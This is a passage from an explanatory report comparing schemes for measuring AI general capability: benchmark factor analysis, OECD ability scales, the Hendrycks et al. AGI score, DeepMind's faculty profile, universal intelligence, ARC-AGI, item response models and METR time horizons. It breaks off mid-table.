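Even a large factor in benchmark scores may not correspond to a single ability inside the models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A high level would be a good reason to expect success on unfamiliar tasks in the deep world, but in the contingent world only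 where developers had worked on the relevant abilities.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world. In its data on 39 benchmarks, the main component accounted for about half the variation. A smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, set apart Anthropic's Claude models of the time, which did well on tasks that involve taking actions and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. This matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

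### Whether the label predicts new tasks

Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a single number, the simple average of the remaining scores, explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but under another family of statistical methods the three factors did worse than the average.

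The test was fairly easy, though. When Zhu hid one professional benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so the hidden tasks were somewhat familiar. Even so, the typical error was almost half a standard deviation. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between close competitors such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Uneven profiles

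AI systems can show a strong general factor even when each has nine strong abilities and one weak one. Suppose three models are at the 60th, 75th and 90th percentiles of people in coding, and at the 10th, 20th and 30th, respectively, in reading images. The two abilities are perfectly correlated across the models, so one factor explains all the variation, yet every model is far worse at reading images than at coding. Factor analysis examines how models differ from one another and discards the average level of each ability, which is needed to compare the models with people.

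Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in the same study. After confirming the general factor in 156 models, they gave ten models from 2025 or earlier some tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, the model looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid reopening boxes already shown to be empty. On the hard version with images, people scored 0.88 out of 1 without a record of earlier moves, while several models scored close to zero even with one. Adding a text description to the images raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. Newer models may have closed this gap, but it could not have been predicted from the general factor.

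*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark did better than a general factor alone. Given one right and one wrong answer that the analysis had not seen, it rated the right one as more likely to be correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the general factor alone. The paper also found that the gains from making models larger were uneven, and that progress on one benchmark could go with worse results on another. A single composite score mixes general ability with benchmark-specific abilities in unknown proportions.

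### Publishing a profile instead

Evaluators could show what a single label hides by publishing a capability profile, which scores each ability separately. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose one covering ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind paper that shares three authors with *Levels of AGI*. For each faculty, testers would report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty affects practical work.

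A profile holds more information than a label, but someone still has to use it to make a decision. Burnell and colleagues, for example, think a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. Requiring every score to be above the median is the weakest-ability rule with a threshold of 50. Under this rule, the system with nine scores of 95 and one of 30 has a significant weakness, because its high scores can't make up for the low one.

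The weakest-ability rule is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile on all ten faculties, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that at least one score is below 50 is 82% (1 − 0.841¹⁰). Evaluators who apply the rule therefore need precise tests, or must allow for the margin of error before declaring a weakness.

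The profile's main advantage is that it lets the person who knows what the system is for choose the rule. If the profile of an "Expert" assistant shows that it is at the 30th percentile for recognising when to consult a human, the furniture shop can let it draft replies and keep staff in charge of refunds. A law that refers to levels has to specify the abilities, the threshold and the rule for combining the abilities, because a legislator cannot leave that choice to each reader.

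## Scales based on human abilities

A legislator who needs a list of abilities could take one from psychology, where researchers have tested people and sorted the results for more than a century. In June 2025 the OECD published a beta version of a scheme that rates AI on nine human abilities. Later that year, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score out of 100 based on a theory of human intelligence. Google DeepMind published a profile of ten faculties in March 2026. The three groups disagree about which abilities to count, which people to compare machines with, and whether to add up the scores.

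### Five levels that experts assign

The OECD has separate scales for language, creativity, problem solving, vision and social interaction. Another scale combines metacognition with critical thinking, and another combines knowledge with learning and memory. The last two, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence, concern robots. More than 50 experts worked on the scales over five years. They also drafted an indicator of consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta version.

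OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes five levels for each ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI researchers have solved, such as retrieval in Google Search, and machines are often faster and more accurate than people at this level. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks. The higher levels include abilities that are only emerging or that nobody has tested, so experts estimate how well AI does. At level 5, AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs reliably, so an occasional success at level 4 does not earn a level 4 rating.

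On the language scale, the experts put models such as GPT-4o at level 3. The models got this rating because they handled several kinds of input and had an advanced grasp of meaning, but made things up and could learn little from new experience, according to *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Robotic intelligence and manipulation got level 2, because robots adapted poorly to new situations. All nine ratings fell between 2 and 3.

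The experts settled these ratings in November 2024, so they describe AI from before GPT-5. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. The project's team said on the European Commission's Futurium platform that keeping the indicators up to date was one of its two priorities for that year.

A rating describes the best that the field can do, and any single system may lack some of the abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI reported that an internal model had generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra had then formalised and verified it. Producing the proof could count towards a rating of the field but not towards a rating of Astra. For the same reason, the furniture shop cannot use the OECD's ratings to choose between two assistants.

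The greater weakness is that levels 4 and 5 have the fewest tests, even though a government would particularly want to know when AI reaches them. The OECD acknowledges this. It planned to launch a monthly survey of an expert panel in 2026 and begin developing missing tests in 2027. The survey would at least show how much the experts disagree, which can't be seen from a single number.

### From ratings to occupations

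The OECD prefers abilities to tasks because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many for policymakers to follow. Its 2026 working paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, uses the OECD's nine abilities to compare AI with whole occupations. The paper's "AI Capability Gap index" measures the difference between the abilities an occupation requires and those AI has. A low value means that AI is close to having the abilities the job requires, so the job is more exposed to AI over the next five to ten years.

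As a simplified example with invented job requirements, suppose AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in manipulation. An office job that requires level 3 in language and level 1 in manipulation has no gap. A furniture fitter's job that requires level 2 in language and level 4 in manipulation has a gap of two levels, all in manipulation.

Office and administrative support has the lowest total gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Production, food preparation and serving, and sales-related jobs come next. The gaps are larger in jobs that rely on judgement, social interaction or physical work that varies from day to day.

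The breakdown by ability is more useful than the total, which can hide a decisive gap. Cooks and waiters are close to office clerks in the index, which may seem odd given how robots scored. If the index simply adds up the gaps, two missing levels in manipulation count the same as one missing level in each of two abilities, but a robot that drops plates cannot work as a waiter. The OECD stresses that some occupations are exposed mainly to language systems and others to robotics, and that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and social choice.

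### A score built on a theory of intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of test results. People who do well on one memory test, for example, tend to do well on others, so psychologists group those tests together. The theory has many narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now draw on it.

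The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each 10 points. A total of 100 would mean AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
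| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
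| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in two school subjects and no marks for storing new memories. Neither model earned any of the four memory-retrieval points for avoiding made-up facts.

These scores are old for this field, and the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no newer models. The lack of newer scores became a problem in September 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive and OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test. It compared Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers had proposed, and noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

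A newer score might not be comparable anyway, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed set of questions. They avoid one because fixed datasets usually cover their subject poorly, and developers sometimes train on similar questions to raise their scores. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. The definition's defence is fair, but if another grader gave a 2026 model 80, it would be hard to tell how much of the 23-point rise came from the model and how much from the grader.

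### DeepMind's profile without a total

DeepMind's profile has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues propose to measure all ten in three stages.

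1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools.
3. Turn the results into the profile, with a margin of error for each faculty.

The tasks should also vary in format and in how hard people find them, since a model may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answer.

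Burnell and colleagues' scheme is the most carefully specified of the three, but the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. They judge existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have been trained on the answers.

To fill the gaps, DeepMind held a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests of those four faculties or of executive functions, with $200,000 in prizes.

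Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one winner in the executive-functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs*, a blog post by one of its two creators, describes the games. In the farm games, a player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, once spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake" but kept building. In the battle games, the player has to work out which creatures beat which and notice when the pattern reverses. The five people who tried the games found them trivial.

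Another entry on executive functions, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), has models draw up staff rotas. A program calculates the best possible rota, and a model's score measures how close its rota is to that one. The average score across all models was 81.5 out of 100 on the smallest rotas (105 shifts) and 28.6 on the largest (3,360 shifts).

Both tests expose weaknesses that a one-word level would hide, but neither result can be used directly in a DeepMind profile. The rota test compares models with a perfect answer rather than with people, and few managers would fill 3,360 shifts by hand. Turn Bench tested only five people. Even if all five won every game, the share of the population who could do so might be as low as 55%, because five people chosen at random would then all succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Designing Games for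 LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the creator of Turn Bench, acknowledges a larger problem, which is that nothing guarantees that good results in such games will carry over to real work.

### How the reference group decides the rank

The choice of people matters as much as their number. If scores in a group follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a system that scores x outperforms a share of the group equal to

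Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a system scores 70 on a reasoning test. In a group with a mean of 60 and a spread of 10, it is one standard deviation above average, at the 84th percentile. In a group with a mean of 75 and the same spread, it is half a standard deviation below average, at the 31st percentile. The system and its answers are the same, but under DeepMind's scheme the first result is a strength and the second a significant weakness.

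DeepMind's reference group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues chose it because they want a wide range of people but also want to predict how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people learn at school. The compromise is reasonable for general abilities, but it would give different results in different countries, because only a small elite has this level of education in some places and nearly everyone has it in others.

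A sample of high-school graduates is a poor comparison group for specialised work. If a hospital compared its X-ray software with such a sample, mediocre software would score at the 99th percentile, because almost none of the graduates could find a collapsed lung. The hospital needs to compare the software with radiologists.

The other two schemes define their human comparison group less clearly. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 on one scale may be a greater achievement than a 3 on another. It plans to make the comparison consistent or to vary it on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they explain that 100 points stand for someone who has mastered every dimension they test. Many graduates would presumably score lower, for example because of gaps in calculus or rhythm. GPT-5's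 score of 57 therefore does not mean that it outperformed 57% of people or that it was 57% as intelligent as a person.

Percentiles also need large samples. With 400 people, the margin of error for a system near the median is about 5 percentage points either way, and only four people would be in the top 1%, so extreme claims are the hardest to support. The top class in *Levels of AGI* requires a system to outperform everyone, which the OECD criticises as difficult to measure in practice. Burnell and colleagues, some of whom worked on that scheme, now use the 99th percentile as their highest example because it is difficult to put a margin of error on a maximum.

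### Equal weights depend on where the lines fall

Even when each of ten abilities is worth ten points, the result depends on how the designers divided the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues split memory into three domains, so it accounts for 30 points, while on-the-spot reasoning accounts for 10. If they had treated memory as one domain, as DeepMind does, GPT-5's weakest area would have counted for much less.

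| | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One ability, shared with knowledge and learning | Three domains | One faculty |
| Social skills | One ability | Spread across several domains | One faculty |
| Physical action | Two abilities | Left out | Part of generation |
| Speed | No scale of its own | One domain | Measured separately |

The choice of weights can change the total considerably. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 66, while doubling the weight of the three memory domains instead would lower it to 50. GPT-5 would still score higher than GPT-4 under any weights that count at least one domain where it improved, because it did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain.

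The weights within domains are odder. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, though few employers would consider the two equally important.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. They share Reynolds's concern that a high total can hide missing long-term memory, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. This answers most of the objection, but using a total at all is hard to reconcile with their comparison of the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. If that comparison is right, adding up the points is the wrong rule, and a rule based on the weakest ability would have given both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero.

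The OECD and DeepMind publish no overall score, so they do not have to combine scores for different abilities. However, DeepMind's testers still have to combine results from many tasks into one score for each faculty. They could average the results or use a statistical model, and Burnell and colleagues leave the choice open.

### One attempt on one day

Most human ability tests rely on the assumption that a person who answers correctly today would probably do so tomorrow. The research on agents' consistency showed that this assumption is risky for AI. A model that gets an easy question right 99% of the time will get it right ten times in a row only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

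On 24 November 2026, DeepMind announced a benchmark of 544 prompts in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), it measures whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, whereas most benchmarks measure the hardest problem a model can solve. DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in a three-week contest to find more everyday tasks that leading models get wrong.

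The March framework partly allows for inconsistency, since Burnell and colleagues list randomness among the sources of error and want testers to report how uncertain each score is. But a margin of error treats inconsistency as a measurement problem. If the furniture shop's assistant quotes the right returns policy only nine times out of ten, the fault is in the product, and more precise testing will not fix it.

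Comparing the reliability of people and models is also harder than comparing their accuracy. A person who sees the same question ten times will remember it, whereas a model usually starts each attempt with no memory of the others. Testers could give people ten similar questions instead, but then they would have to test the models the same way.

Some abilities cannot be tested in a single session. Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term storage with questions about yesterday's conversation or last weekend's film. Putting the whole exam into one long conversation would mostly measure how much text the model can hold at once.

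### Memory in the model or in the software

The three schemes differ on how much help a system may have. Developers often compensate for a model's poor memory by giving it long texts or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that long texts are expensive to process and overload the model's attention, so the method fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that search can find facts but can't replace learning from experience.

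Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They would test the whole system, including any tools built into it, and measure how well it keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. A system that writes good notes and rereads them might therefore get a respectable memory score under their approach but no points for storage under the other.

DeepMind's view suits the shop better. If the assistant remembers that a customer has already complained twice, it hardly matters whether that memory is stored in the model or in a file. The view of Hendrycks and colleagues is more useful for forecasting what the model could do in a new setting, where nobody has built the notes file yet. Memory outside the model can greatly affect results, as shown by GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which differed mainly because one harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

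Burnell and colleagues admit that, under DeepMind's approach, a test of historical knowledge measures a system's ability to search instead of its memory if the system can use the internet. They have no general solution beyond giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

### Whether human abilities suit machines

All three schemes assume that the abilities psychologists use to divide up the human mind are also useful for dividing up AI capability. Hendrycks and colleagues support this by pointing out that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a list of its parts has to come from them. The OECD adds that human abilities change slowly, which keeps the scale steady while AI improves, and that policymakers understand a comparison with people better than a benchmark score.

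One objection to these divisions is that psychologists based them on which test results correlate in people. Nobody has shown that the same results correlate in machines, and GPT-5's results give some reason for doubt. Within working memory, it got full marks for remembering text and none for remembering sounds. Within auditory processing, it got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm. Its working memory score of 4 combines very different results, so it would not help predict how GPT-5 would do on another memory task.

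This is only one model, and part of the unevenness may reflect which features OpenAI had built into the product. The larger studies of AI models do not support the human divisions either. They found one dominant factor, or three in one case, but their benchmarks covered too few abilities for all ten to appear.

A test may also lose its meaning when the test-taker is not a person. Someone who can read and summarise a contract can almost certainly count the letters in a word. Language models receive text as numbered chunks rather than letters, so they could write fluent summaries yet miscount the r's in "strawberry". Human tests never had to check for this combination of strength and weakness, because people hardly ever have it. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the creator of Turn Bench, makes a similar point about jobs. Decades of research link people's test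 results to their success at work, but very little research does this for language models.

This also weakens the OECD's comparison with occupations. Lists of job requirements leave out whatever nearly every human applicant can do, such as answering a customer's question without making up a returns policy. They can also include abilities that a machine does not need, such as a good memory for the policy, which an AI shop assistant can look up each time. The gap index could therefore understate the gap between AI and the requirements of some jobs and overstate it for others.

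Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think some parts of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to AI, and they call their list a starting point. They say a company deploying a system must also test it on the actual job. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human tests as a way to find out whether a system has the underlying abilities or is compensating for their absence.

Researchers could test this disagreement by measuring the ten faculties in many systems and checking whether the profile predicts success on new kinds of work better than a single average does. The closest existing evidence is discouraging, since Zhu's three factors predicted results on professional tasks barely better than one number did. But those factors came from ordinary benchmarks, and tests designed to isolate each faculty might do better. Until someone runs the experiment, it is sensible to use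 a profile based on human abilities to look for weaknesses, but doubtful whether the profile can predict how those weaknesses will affect a system's performance.

### Abilities that people lack

A checklist of human abilities leaves out abilities that people do not have. Some AI systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and some produce finished images directly. Burnell and colleagues expect AI to develop more abilities that fit none of the faculties on their list, and leave these to later versions. They already include one, reading text without seeing it. Since no person can do this, they suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

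The OECD distinguishes two ways that AI can surpass people. A system is quantitatively superhuman if it does what people do, but faster or more accurately, and qualitatively superhuman if it does something people cannot do at all. The OECD's current scales end at full human equivalence, so they cannot measure qualitatively superhuman abilities, but the OECD may extend them to do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues aimed only to define human-level AI, so they do not see this as a defect. They separately define other systems that governments should worry about, including an AI that could create a pandemic virus or run a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid, and note that such systems may arrive before AGI. A government that waited for a high total score could therefore miss them, since a model might be able to attack the grid while scoring zero for rhythm, memory and drawing circles.

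The ceiling also prevents the scale from measuring some ordinary progress. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that could prove new theorems would not score higher in that subject.

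## Scales based on task difficulty and learning efficiency

A model that has reached the top of a human scale can still improve, and measuring that improvement requires a scale that extends beyond human performance. Some scales grade tasks by difficulty and rate a system by how hard a task it can complete. Others measure how little experience a system needs to learn something new.

### Universal intelligence

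The most general proposal is older than modern language models. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions, such as a game of chess or a furniture shop. The formal definition adds up the agent's results over all environments μ in a set E:

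Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

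An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million, so simple environments dominate the score. Legg and Hutter apply this measure to the chess computer Deep Blue, which DeepMind's scheme rated a Virtuoso in its narrow field. Its universal intelligence is very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

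The weights reflect complexity, which differs from difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting also makes the measure a poor guide to how well an agent would do useful work. Describing the furniture shop and its customers would take far more than 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), yet even an environment of that length has a weight of only 2^(−1000). An agent could fail at customer service, and at almost everything else people pay for, without noticeably affecting its score.

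### Why nobody can compute it

Suppose a tester has written a 500-bit program that describes an environment. This shows that K, the length of the shortest such program, is at most 500. To show that K is exactly 500, the tester would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those will still be running when the tester checks, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. The sum in the universal intelligence measure also covers infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes a practical test hard to build, and offers an approximation instead.

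The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the choice of a "reference machine". Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, and that this length is small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight falls exponentially with K, so a translator of only 20 bits could change the weight by a factor of about a million. Two testers using different machines could therefore rank the same agents differently.

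In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a version that testers could run. They replaced K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable, and drew a finite sample of environments. They left out environments in which the agent's actions make no difference, and balanced the rewards so that random behaviour would earn zero on average. The test starts with simple environments and gets harder as the agent succeeds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called it an "anytime" test because testers can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer they continue. However, testers must still choose a reference machine, and success in abstract environments may not carry over to real work.

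### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can increase a system's skill with enough training data. Suppose two employees each settle nine out of ten complaints, one after studying 20 old cases and the other after studying 20,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

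ARC Prize's benchmarks are meant to measure learning efficiency. The tasks are designed to require only what *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its latest benchmark, calls core knowledge: objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The tasks contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take an average of about 30 seconds per task in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

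ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few possible actions, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. ARC Prize counts the actions the player needs to finish each level the first time, including those spent exploring. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI scores

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human baseline. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%.

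Human performance is therefore the unit of measurement here too. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for a level is an action count taken from the players who finished it. If four out of ten finish, the baseline is the third-best player's count, so a score of 100% means matching a fairly typical successful player rather than a typical person.

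In March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Even with the ratio squared, any completed level earns roughly 4% or more, because ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions. The models must therefore have failed nearly all the levels. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark in the better of its two harnesses. According to ARC Prize, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

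### What the action count leaves out

An action count does not measure other resources. The rules do not penalise an AI for reasoning between moves, although this reasoning costs money. At maximum effort, Astra's run cost about $315 for each of the 55 games in the test set, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but its run cost much more per game.

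The count also leaves out what a model learned before the test. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on many puzzles like those in the first two versions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt did not mention it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful. But efficiency in Chollet's sense depends on all the relevant experience a system has had, and outsiders cannot measure that for a commercial model.

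Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be limited evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this after Astra's result. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games test a narrow sample of those skills and have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

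The way ARC Prize selects tasks is another reason for caution. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC-AGI as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Such tasks are good for finding a gap between people and machines, but a model that matches people on them may still lag behind on other tasks. Failing them also does not mean a model cannot learn well elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether models that produce the right grid in ARC-AGI-1 have learned a rule they can reuse in closely related tasks.

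### Putting systems and tasks on one scale

Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. The simplest, which NIST uses for its benchmark statistics, is ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d, where the chance of success p depends only on the gap between ability a and difficulty d. A system's ability is therefore the difficulty of the tasks it gets right half the time.

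An analyst who doesn't know the task difficulties in advance can estimate them from a table of which systems solved which tasks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. A task that only strong systems solve gets a high difficulty, and a system that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

Unlike average scores, this kind of scale can compare systems that took different tests, as long as the tests share some questions. Suppose the furniture shop tested its old model on January's questions and its new one on June's, with 100 questions common to both. The shop can use those 100 questions to work out how much harder June's test was, and so compare the models fairly. Testers can also add harder tasks to the scale when models master the old ones, provided that some systems attempt both.

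However, the numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar model. Doing without an external unit lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. The shop can tell that a model scoring 169 is stronger than one scoring 166, but not whether either can handle a refund.

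The simple model also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system. If one system does better on code than on images, and another does the reverse, a single number for each will mispredict both. A more important limitation for a buyer is that the model cannot predict how a system will do on a new task, because the task has no measured difficulty until several systems have tried it.

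### Rating what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues try to solve this by determining difficulty from the task itself. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing demands on one ability or kind of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of these rubrics and describes the rating process. The language model GPT-4o reads a question and rates it from 0 to 5 on each scale, according to how much that ability or knowledge contributes to completing the task. The scales include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowledge of natural science, and social cognition.

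Suppose a customer writes, "My sofa came without legs and I'm moving house on Friday." The message might score 2 for verbal comprehension and 0 for natural science. It might score 3 for social cognition because the customer has not said what they want. The shop could assign these scores before any AI system had tried to answer the message.

Zhou and colleagues place each system's abilities on the same scales. Neither the demands nor the abilities are measured relative to a population, so the rubric's definition of a 3 stays the same when different people take the test, whereas a percentile changes. They use the demands, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to build an "assessor", a program that predicts whether a system will succeed on a particular question. They report high predictive power on unseen questions, including ones from new tasks and new benchmarks.

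An assessor that can identify the messages an assistant is likely to get wrong would be more useful to the shop than an overall score, because the shop could send those messages to a person. Staff who know only that the assistant succeeds 90% of the time don't know which replies to check. The earlier studies of a general factor in AI test scores mostly predicted a model's average on a benchmark, which doesn't identify the individual tasks it is likely to fail.

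The ratings need checking, though, because if GPT-4o misjudges what a question demands, the error affects every prediction based on that rating. Testers could have people rate a sample, as they should when an AI system marks answers. A deeper problem is that the rubrics describe demands in human terms. The scales do not depend on a human population, but they still rely on human ideas of difficulty, which may not suit machines. Counting the letters in "strawberry" would presumably get a low rating on every scale, although language models have failed at it. An assessor can learn such exceptions only if the ratings distinguish them from questions that are easy for the models.

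### Measuring difficulty in working time

METR measures AI capability in a familiar unit, the time people take to complete a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four steps of the measurement.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them.
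2. It gives AI agents the same tasks, usually with six attempts at each.
3. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is

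ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × log₂(h/t),

where β is the change in log-odds each time the task length doubles. This is an item response model in which the logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 halvings shorter than 8 hours:

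t = 8/2^2.31 ≈ 1.6 hours.

The same calculation gives the lengths for other success rates.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
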